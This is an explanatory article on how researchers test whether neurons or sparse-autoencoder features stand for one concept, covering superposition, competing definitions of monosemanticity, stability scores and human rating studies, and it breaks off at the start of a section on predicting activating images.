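# Measuring whether a neuron stands for one concept: human tests, automated scores and tests of hierarchy

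## Neurons, features and two ways of getting one concept per unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic done by units called neurons. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable thing, such as the head of a dog, and polysemantic if it responds to several things with no evident connection. They have tried many ways of measuring which kind a neuron is, from panels of people who look at the inputs it responds to, to scores that a second AI model assigns.

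### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron receives a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

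The number $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input, and the neuron fires when $a$ is above zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer, written as a single list or vector, are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of the network will respond to, and researchers can find out only by examining the trained network.

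Single neurons are not obviously the right units to study, because a layer's activations form a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and one could describe that point along any other set of axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the neurons' own axes are special. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line concepts up with neurons. Other parts of a network lack this property. For example, one could scramble all the axes of the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input, and undo the scrambling in the next set of weights without changing the model's behavior. Asking what a single axis means there makes little sense, and the paper uses the word "neuron" only for layers where that question makes sense.

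### Why researchers want one concept per unit

Weights are easier to read when the neurons they connect are monosemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars. Its weights connect it to earlier neurons for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons stand for can see from the weights that windows above wheels probably mean a car. Weights between polysemantic neurons are harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

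Elhage and colleagues also have a safety motive. They would like to show, for example, that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, and a complete list of the concepts the model represents would help. If each neuron stood for one concept, listing the neurons would produce that list. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes breaking models into interpretable components as the long-term agenda of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, though over the past year the team has moved much of its effort to safety work that should bring benefits sooner.

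### The neuron for cats and cars

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. Neuroscientists knew of something similar in brains, which they called "mixed selectivity". The famous example comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about making pictures of what a neuron responds to by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. A single run tends to show only part of what a neuron responds to, so the article's method produces several pictures at once and adds a term to the objective that makes them differ. For one neuron, the pictures showed various kinds of balls, which is still one idea. For unit 55 in a layer called mixed4e, they showed cats, foxes and cars. The article called such neurons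 "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggested that neurons may not be the right units of meaning.

Olah and colleagues returned to the same neuron and reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that these don't share a subtle visual property that would make the neuron stand for one unnamed concept, because the synthesised pictures show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. On their account, a neuron can respond to varied patterns without being polysemantic. The same network has a neuron for dog heads that draws on one set of earlier neurons for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. They count it as a dog-head neuron even though it responds to two quite different patterns of pixels.

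Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The mixture is often harder to see. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models seem to stand for one concept when judged by the inputs that activate them most, but further checking shows that they respond more weakly to other things.

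### Superposition as the explanation

Olah and colleagues thought they had seen how training produces a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. InceptionV1 has a car neuron, but they found no equally pure car detector in the next layer. The car signal went instead to a number of neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell which one is present as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

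Elhage and colleagues turned the suggestion into a general hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. They tested the idea in tiny networks where they knew the true concepts because they had made them up. Each network squeezes a list of concept strengths $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

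$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

The smallest interesting case is two concepts stored in one dimension. Let $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network recovers the concepts as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, then $h = 1$ and the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, at strength 1, then $h = -1$ and the outputs are 0 and 1, which is also correct. If both are present at strength 1, they cancel, so $h = 0$ and the network loses both. How well this works therefore depends on how often the two concepts occur together. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur in one out of ten thousand.

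As expected, when concepts were common, a trained network with five hidden dimensions and 20 concepts kept only the five most important. As concepts became rarer, the network stored more of them, first in opposed pairs like the one above, then in more complicated arrangements. A layer that stores concepts along such directions will have polysemantic neurons, because each neuron's axis picks up part of several concepts. Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the cat and car evidence and that most neurons are legible as they are.

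### Constraining the network, or extracting features afterwards

If ordinary neurons respond to too many concepts to be useful, one remedy is to change the network's design or training so that each neuron comes closer to representing a single concept. This produces constrained neurons. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks by adding a penalty on the hidden activations, though this increased the networks' errors. For full-sized models, researchers have tried new activation functions and training with nearly all weights held at zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025).

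Constraints of this sort do not guarantee one concept per neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. A small calculation shows how this can happen. It uses four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next word, and a layer with a single neuron that is either on or off. The usual training loss for language models is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

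If the neuron is on only for the first context, the model predicts that context's word with certainty and has zero loss there. In each of the other three contexts, it has to guess among three words, and its loss is $\ln 3$. The average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for the first two contexts and off for the last two, the model always guesses between two words, and its average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will favour this polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. Such changes could still partly succeed, and Gao and colleagues report some units that are exactly monosemantic alongside others that are not.

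The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and train a second model to decompose its activations into units called extracted features. This doesn't affect the original network's performance, which is a decisive advantage for a large commercial model. But the two methods produce different kinds of unit, and the difference matters for every later measurement. A constrained neuron is part of the network and directly affects its output, whereas an extracted feature belongs to the second model and may clearly stand for one concept yet represent the original network incompletely or inaccurately.

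### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for extraction is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and "sparse" means it must do so with only a few of its units active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the idea in a line of research on sparse coding that goes back decades. The equations below follow *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

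Researchers first run the original network on a great many inputs and record the activations at one place in it. Each record is a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers. The SAE's encoder converts $x$ into the activations of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

This is the neuron formula again, so each feature has an activation on each input, just as a neuron does. In a well-trained SAE nearly all of the $F$ activations are zero on any given input. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few that are not. Every feature has its own direction $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$, a vector of $D$ numbers, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations:

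$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following quantity small, on average over the recorded vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i} \rVert$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

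Suppose an SAE has three features in two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1, and the recorded vector is $(3, 4)$. The SAE could rebuild this vector from the first two features with activations 3 and 4, or from the third alone with activation 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single feature, so training pushes the SAE toward the single feature. With more features than dimensions, there are always many ways to rebuild a vector, and the sparsity penalty selects among them.

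Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on the one with 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 of those features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third that the features do not describe. Roughly 65% of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

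The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, without reference to meaning. Researchers hope that the parts found this way will match concepts, and often they seem to. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for monuments and popular tourist attractions in general. Whether a particular feature stands for one concept still has to be tested, just as it does for a neuron.

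### Four invented neurons

A small made-up example illustrates the difficulties. A collection of 1,000 images contains 100 of dogs, 100 of cats, 100 of cars and 700 of other things. Ten of the dogs are golden retrievers. Four neurons, which could equally be extracted features, each fire on some of the images. For simplicity, a neuron either fires or does not.

| Neuron | Golden retrievers (10) | Other dogs (90) | Cats (100) | Cars (100) | Other images (700) |
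|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C looks like the neuron from InceptionV1 and is the obvious one to reject as monosemantic, unless its 50 cats and 50 cars turn out to share something that the labels "cat" and "car" leave out. D looks like a dog neuron, but it covers many concepts if each breed counts as one, and only 10 of its 100 firings are on golden retrievers. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a neuron that fires on every case of a concept and on much else may be polysemantic, or may stand for something more general than the concept being tested.

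A is perfectly selective if the concept is "golden retriever", but as a dog detector it misses nine dogs out of ten. B fires only on dogs, and a person shown a page of those images would readily label them "dogs", because nothing on the page shows that the ten golden retrievers are missing. But "any dog except a golden retriever" is an odd thing to call a concept, and if it isn't one, it is hard to say what B stands for.

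## What counts as a single concept

Whether neuron B is monosemantic depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, lists five criteria in current use, and a unit can meet one but fail another. A unit may count as monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, if it reliably detects a particular concept, if a short description in ordinary language captures its behaviour, if it plays a single causal role in the network's computation, or if nobody can split it into smaller components.

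### The five criteria on four neurons

The firings on the 1,000 invented images are enough to apply the criteria of coherence, detection and short description.

| Neuron | Coherent inputs? | What it detects | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Every golden retriever; 10 of 100 dogs | "Golden retrievers" |
| B | Yes | 90 of 100 dogs | "Dogs", wrong on 10 images |
| C | No | 50 of 100 cats and 50 of 100 cars | "Cats and cars", wrong on 100 images |
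| D | Yes | Every dog | "Dogs" |

Neuron B does well here because calling it a dog neuron is wrong on only 1% of the images, and the exact description, "dogs other than golden retrievers", is still short.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria make a unit monosemantic. The unit must correspond to one variable that makes a causal difference to what the model computes, and splitting the unit into smaller parts must not give a better explanation at the level of detail, or grain, that the researcher has chosen. According to the paper, the remaining criteria either give inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

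The table is not enough to settle these two, because both depend on how later layers use the neuron. Suppose a later neuron fires whenever A or B does. The network then has a variable for "dog", but A and B share it, so neither maps onto it alone. Suppose instead that the network is a classifier with separate labels for "golden retriever" and "other dog", and A feeds the first label and B the second. Each neuron now maps onto a variable that the network uses, so B passes. "Any dog except a golden retriever" may be an odd concept for a person, but under this definition that would only make B harder to understand, not polysemantic.

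Whether C counts as a single concept depends on how later layers use its output, which is the same for a cat as for a car. If they use it only as a sign of a street scene, C could pass despite its mixed inputs. But C may instead raise both a "fur" neuron and a "wheel" neuron, so that other neurons have to cancel whichever is wrong. In that case C would fail, because splitting it into a cat part and a car part would explain the cancelling. Splitting D by breed would explain nothing more if later layers treat all dogs alike.

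The splitting rule excludes only units that are too broad. A neuron that responds only to golden retrievers on lawns, seen from the left, would pass it. Only the causal-variable requirement could exclude that neuron.

### One unit for each concept

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) base their definition on what the units are used for. Researchers often explain a model's output by crediting it to the units that contributed most, but this explanation means little if a unit could stand for several things. Words in the input have this problem. In a syllogism about Socrates, the token "Socrates" is a name, the subject of a premise and a term in a logical pattern, so one can't tell from a high score for that token which of these mattered. Zhang and Wang see less of a problem with image patches. A patch showing a dog's ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, but these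 readings are few and closely related.

They propose that units and concepts should ideally correspond one to one. This breaks down into four conditions:

- each unit stands for only one concept (monosemanticity);
- each concept has only one unit (non-redundancy);
- every concept has a unit (completeness);
- every unit has a concept (no dead units).

They add that only a few units should be active on any input, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is clear.

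The conditions fail in predictable ways when the number of units differs from the number of concepts. If there are fewer units than concepts, some concepts go without a unit or some units have to cover several, so a unit can be polysemantic simply because the dictionary is too small. If there are more units than concepts, some units do nothing useful or several duplicate the same concept.

The number of concepts depends on how finely they are divided. If the list of concepts is "dog", "cat" and "car", then D is the dog unit, A and B are extra dog units, and C covers two concepts. If the list separates golden retrievers from other dogs, A and B each cover their own concept, and D covers two. D is then polysemantic in the same sense as C, although nothing in the network has changed. Zhang and Wang accept this and define monosemanticity only for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

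This definition and the causal one can disagree because Zhang and Wang use the concepts people want in an explanation, whereas the causal definition takes its variables from the model. Zhang and Wang say their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for causal claims. Nobody has a complete list of a large language model's concepts, so nobody can check the correspondence directly. Zhang and Wang instead test whether written descriptions predict activations, with special attention to the units that contribute most.

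### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a test that needs no list of concepts. They ask whether the units are distinguishable, meaning that an activation vector could have come from only one combination of them. As in an SAE, they write the vector as a sum of directions $d_j$, each of length 1, with at most $K$ of the coefficients $\delta_j$ different from zero:

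$$m = \sum_j \delta_j d_j$$

The coherence $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions, $\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle d_i, d_j \rangle|$. It is 0 if all directions are at right angles and 1 if two of them coincide. (The overlap is an adjusted inner product, because activation vectors for unrelated things tend to share a common direction that makes them look alike.) The decomposition is unique whenever

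$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

With ten active units, the limit is $1/19 \approx 0.053$, so in the adjusted geometry every pair of directions must be within about three degrees of a right angle.

The proof is short. Suppose two different combinations of at most ten units gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 20 units, with coefficients $h_i$, that adds up to zero. Its squared length consists of the squares $h_i^2$ and a cross term for each pair of units, and the cross terms can cancel at most $19\mu$ times the sum of the squares:

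$$\Big\lVert \sum_i h_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 \;\ge\; (1 - 19\mu) \sum_i h_i^2$$

If $\mu$ is below $1/19$, the right-hand side is positive and the sum cannot be zero, which is a contradiction. The three SAE directions used earlier, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, break the condition because their coherence with ordinary inner products is 0.8, above the limit of $1/3$ for two active units. The vector $(3,4)$ had two decompositions into these directions.

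Few real dictionaries could meet this condition for every pair of units and every input, so Hu and colleagues turn it into a score. For a fraction $q$, let $K_q$ be the smallest number such that at least that fraction of inputs activate at most $K_q$ units, and let $\mu_q$ be the smallest value such that at least that fraction of pairs overlap by at most $\mu_q$. The stability score $q^*$ is the largest $q$ for which $\mu_q < 1/(2K_q - 1)$. For example, if 90% of inputs activate at most ten units and 90% of pairs overlap by at most 0.04, the condition holds at 90%. If the limits must rise to 14 units and an overlap of 0.05 to cover 95%, the condition fails at 95%, because $1/27$ is about 0.037. The score is therefore between 90% and 95%.

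The earlier *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported a stability of 0.5% for neurons and 68.2% for SAE features. The features accounted for only 48.8% of the variance in the activations. The 2026 paper compares several SAE designs. A new one, which ignores weak activations whether positive or negative, scored above 98% in all eight combinations of model and dataset. TopK, a common design, scored between 30% and 54% when set to keep the 50 strongest features on each input.

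Much of this reflects the number of active features. When Hu and colleagues cut that number from 50 to 20 for the language model Gemma 2 2B, the TopK score rose from 39% to 85%, while the share of variance explained fell from 89% to 80%. High scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the proof requires every pair to meet the limit. A dictionary of 221,000 units has about 24 billion pairs, so even with a score of 99.8%, about 50 million pairs may not meet it.

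To test whether stability is related to meaning, Hu and colleagues randomly drew ten units from each SAE at each layer or image-generation step they studied. For each unit, they drew up to ten inputs that activated it. A language model found the largest group of those inputs that shared one reasonably specific concept, and people checked its answers. For image generators, people did all the judging. A unit's monosemanticity score is the fraction of its inputs that belong to that group. A, B and D would all score 1, while C would score about 0.6 on average, because ten random draws from an even mix of cats and cars usually include more of one than the other.

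Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, the rank correlation between stability and monosemanticity was 0.71. Within the eight individual settings, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. Each of the 40 points is an average over dozens of units, so the result is about differences between dictionaries and doesn't show which units in a dictionary are monosemantic. Sparsity may also explain part of the correlation, since fewer active units raise stability by definition and could also make each unit more selective.

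Hu and colleagues call distinguishability necessary for monosemanticity but not sufficient. It clearly isn't sufficient. The axes of a layer's activation space are at right angles, so their coherence is zero and every decomposition along them is unique, yet C could lie on one of those axes. (Neurons score badly in the experiments because Hu and colleagues use the directions in which neurons write to the rest of the network, and these do overlap.)

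Their condition also may not be necessary. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ have a coherence of 0.6, above the limit of $1/3$, but every vector in the plane can be written as a combination of the two in exactly one way. Directions for "dog" and "golden retriever" might well overlap because every golden retriever is a dog, and the score would penalise them even if both had a clear meaning. Moreover, the network computes each neuron's activation, so D fires only on dogs however close its output direction is to another neuron's.

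The units that pass this test rarely match human concepts one for one. Hu and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe word meanings using a set of basic components. A single unit matched a component almost completely in only about 1% of cases. On average, the best single unit covered about a quarter of the entries for a component, and about a third of the entries that activated it were outside that component. Hu and colleagues conclude that their units are finer-grained than human concepts. The outside entries suggest that the boundaries may also differ, although the search for the best unit rewarded coverage as well as purity.

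### Whether anything fixes the grain

Critics doubt that there is any fact about what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog" or more complicated. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue more generally against looking for the one true decomposition of a network. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. The firing of a brain cell is a simple step at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at the level below. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what a network does, and the best choice may vary with the purpose.

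Selectivity does not show whether a dictionary divides concepts at the right level of detail. A dictionary with a unit for every input would be perfectly selective but useless. The SAE's sparsity penalty can also favour needlessly narrow units. For example, six units, two active at a time, could describe pictures of shapes in three colours and three forms, but so could nine units, one for each combination. If "red" and "circle" have directions at right angles and each is present at strength 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the pair and $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.4\lambda$ for a single "red circle" unit. All nine combination units would pass any test of coherence.

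Whether a neuron stands for one concept depends on the grain, but a neuron can fail at every grain. D passes at the grain of species and fails at the grain of breeds. B fails at both, because it misses some dogs and responds to many breeds. C fails at every grain, unless the cats and cars it responds to share some unnamed property.

Some researchers hope that the network itself will determine what counts as a single concept. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, so how faithfully an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. But a coarse explanation and a detailed one might both be faithful. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay about causal inference in general, argues that researchers must choose the variables before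 testing any causal claim, and that the formal methods don't determine that choice. If so, asking for "a single causally relevant variable" already assumes a particular level of detail.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more ambitious reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features out of a total of $M$, that the features' directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable, and that every set of $K$ features occurs together in freely varying strengths. They then prove that no other dictionary of size $M$ can represent every activation vector exactly with at most $K$ active features, and that no dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than $K$. An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. They give the example of someone who always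 sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins one word for the two. To describe a tree on its own, that person then needs both the new word and another word meaning "without the sidewalk". Under these assumptions, the network's own features determine how finely to divide its concepts.

The theorem does not cover the coloured shapes, however, because their features do not vary freely: no shape is both red and green, and each colour is either present or absent. It does not cover breeds either, since the golden retriever feature never appears without the dog feature. For families of features like these, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result that determines approximately when each sufficiently common feature fires but does not uniquely determine its direction.

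Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, usually gave almost no matches and never more than 15%. They also report that large SAEs recover both broad and narrow features. So much agreement would be surprising if each SAE divided the space arbitrarily. But it doesn't prove that the shared directions are basic, and nearly a third of the directions in the smaller SAEs did not persist in all the larger ones.

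### Whether networks consist of features at all

Peng and colleagues assume that a network's representations are built from features. Considerable evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent some concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that networks represent everything as directions, and that each direction stands for something people can understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the whole network, as the plan to establish safety by listing a model's concepts requires.

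One objection is that some internal variables may have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, computer programs often keep a counter of how many times they have repeated a step. A network unit that did this would have a single causal role, but the inputs that activated it might look random. It could meet the causal definition of monosemanticity and still fail any test based on looking at inputs. Williams and colleagues recommend separating the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the thing it represents. Even if the vehicles are directions, people may not have words for the contents.

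A deeper doubt is that a system can contain knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program may rank one move above another because it has searched through thousands of positions. It stores the final ranking, but the reasons for it are spread across the search rather than held in a single variable. Language models may likewise follow a rule through many overlapping tendencies, with no unit that stands for the rule. Even where there is a feature, such as one for Arabic text, finding it does not explain how the network recognises Arabic.

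Defenders can point out that features capture much of a network's activity. The new SAE design of Hu and colleagues accounted for 95% to 97% of the variance in the language-model activations they compared. But those percentages describe the vectors at particular places in a network, not the computation between them, which is what the chess example is about.

These doubts don't rule out claims about a single unit. D may stand for dogs even if much of what the network represents has no unit of its own. The doubts matter more for claims about a whole network, because a dictionary could leave something out without lowering its share of monosemantic units.

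## Tests with human raters

The most direct way to test whether a unit stands for one concept is to show people inputs that activate it. Researchers have asked people to rate units on a scale, to predict which of two new inputs activates a unit, and to pick out an input that does not belong. The results depend heavily on the task and on which inputs people see, so neuron C, which responds to cats and cars, would score badly in some versions and almost perfectly in others.

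### The 0 to 14 rubric

Bricken and colleagues used a rubric to compare the neurons of their small language model with the SAE features they had extracted from it. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated the units without knowing which were neurons and which were features. For each unit, Jermyn looked at text that activated it and at the next tokens it made more likely, formed an interpretation, and gave points on five questions.

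| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| Do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| Do the next tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those next tokens don't fit, does the size of the effect separate them from the ones that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a unit with full marks on the third question has no misfits for the fourth.

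Bricken and colleagues thought that their earlier work had relied too much on top-activating inputs, so they divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn scored intervals separately against the overall interpretation. Suppose that neuron C fires at strength 10 on its 50 cats and at strength 4 on its 50 cars. Its top 20 images would all show cats, and the cars would appear only in a lower interval, so a rater who saw only the top images would call it a cat neuron.

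Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval for features scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones, so some features may have had a clear meaning only when they were strongly active.

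The 12-point gap is too wide for a slightly generous rater to explain. But only one person, from the team that built the SAE, did the rating, and the test covered one layer of one very small model.

The rubric also measures something a little different from monosemanticity, because it doesn't forbid interpretations with two parts. Suppose a rater accepts "cats and cars" as an interpretation of C, and C's effects on the output fit both halves. The rater could then give 3 points for confidence, 5 for the activating inputs and 3 for the effects, for a total of 11, well above 8, even with no points for specificity. D could get full marks on everything else and still lose a point or two for specificity, since "dog" is less specific than "golden retriever". Only the specificity question would separate C from D, and it also lowers the scores of good broad concepts. The zeros for real neurons suggest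 that most of them were harder to describe than C, or that Jermyn did not accept lists.

### Ratings of different kinds of SAE

Later studies asked more people simpler questions, usually to check that a new kind of SAE had not made features harder to understand. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested a design that decides separately whether a feature is active and how active it is. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from, and rated whether each was interpretable ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No"), paying particular attention to its strongest examples.

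With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the new design averaged 0.13 higher than the standard one, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that the new features were at least comparable. Only one person rated each feature, so the study could not measure whether two raters would agree on a feature.

In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers then asked more directly whether a feature was "mostly monosemantic". Five raters judged this from examples across the feature's full range of activation. They gave 405 ratings, five for each of 81 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs were gated, TopK or JumpReLU, a new design in which a feature counts as active only above a threshold set in training. All three designs received similar ratings. With 135 ratings per design, spread over several layers and levels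 of sparsity, the study could have detected a large difference between the designs but not a small one.

Raters have more than once found SAE features clearly more interpretable than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people rate the interpretability of units from Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen SAE features 52.8. The 30 features that mattered most for matching verbs to subjects averaged 62.3, and the 30 that mattered most in a task about people's professions averaged 81.5. Neurons chosen by their importance in the same two tasks averaged 30.2 and 36.0, close to the average for random neurons.

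These numbers are less dramatic than the medians of 0 and 12, though in the same direction, perhaps partly because a 0–100 slider lets people give a middling score to a unit they only half understand. The raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expected a random sample of people to vary more. They also noticed that raters often described a feature by subject matter, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A monosemantic unit can get a wrong description because people don't look for the kind of thing it responds to.

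In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 features from each SAE, using each feature's top 20 examples. They expected that they had wrongly passed some polysemantic features and wrongly failed some abstract ones whose pattern was hard to spot.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

A unit's top-activating inputs also depend on which inputs the researchers searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They studied BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

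The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had an obvious theme within each dataset, but the themes were unrelated. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked only at the Quora questions would have called it a neuron for song titles.

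To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew sets of ten sentences from four datasets totaling about 625,000 sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, others contained the top sentences for one of 33 random directions in activation space, and the rest contained random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

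| Sentences in the set | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore not imaginary. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. So a pattern among a neuron's ten top sentences is very weak evidence that the neuron stands for that pattern.

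Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together within a region tend to be alike. The sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood, so they share a theme even if the direction itself has no meaning. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the others also accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion remained when these questions were excluded.

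Some meanings were consistent across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, since random fluctuations would give a steady trend in only 1.7% of cases in one dataset and much more rarely in all four.

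These 768 numbers are arguably not neurons in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. If so, it would be unsurprising that they did no better than random directions, and the experiment would show less about neurons. But for any unit, the choice of dataset can still hide a second concept or make a broad concept look narrow. C looks like a cat neuron in a collection with cats but no cars, and like a car neuron if the reverse is true. D looks exactly like A if the only dogs in the collection are golden retrievers.

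### Predicting which image activates a unit

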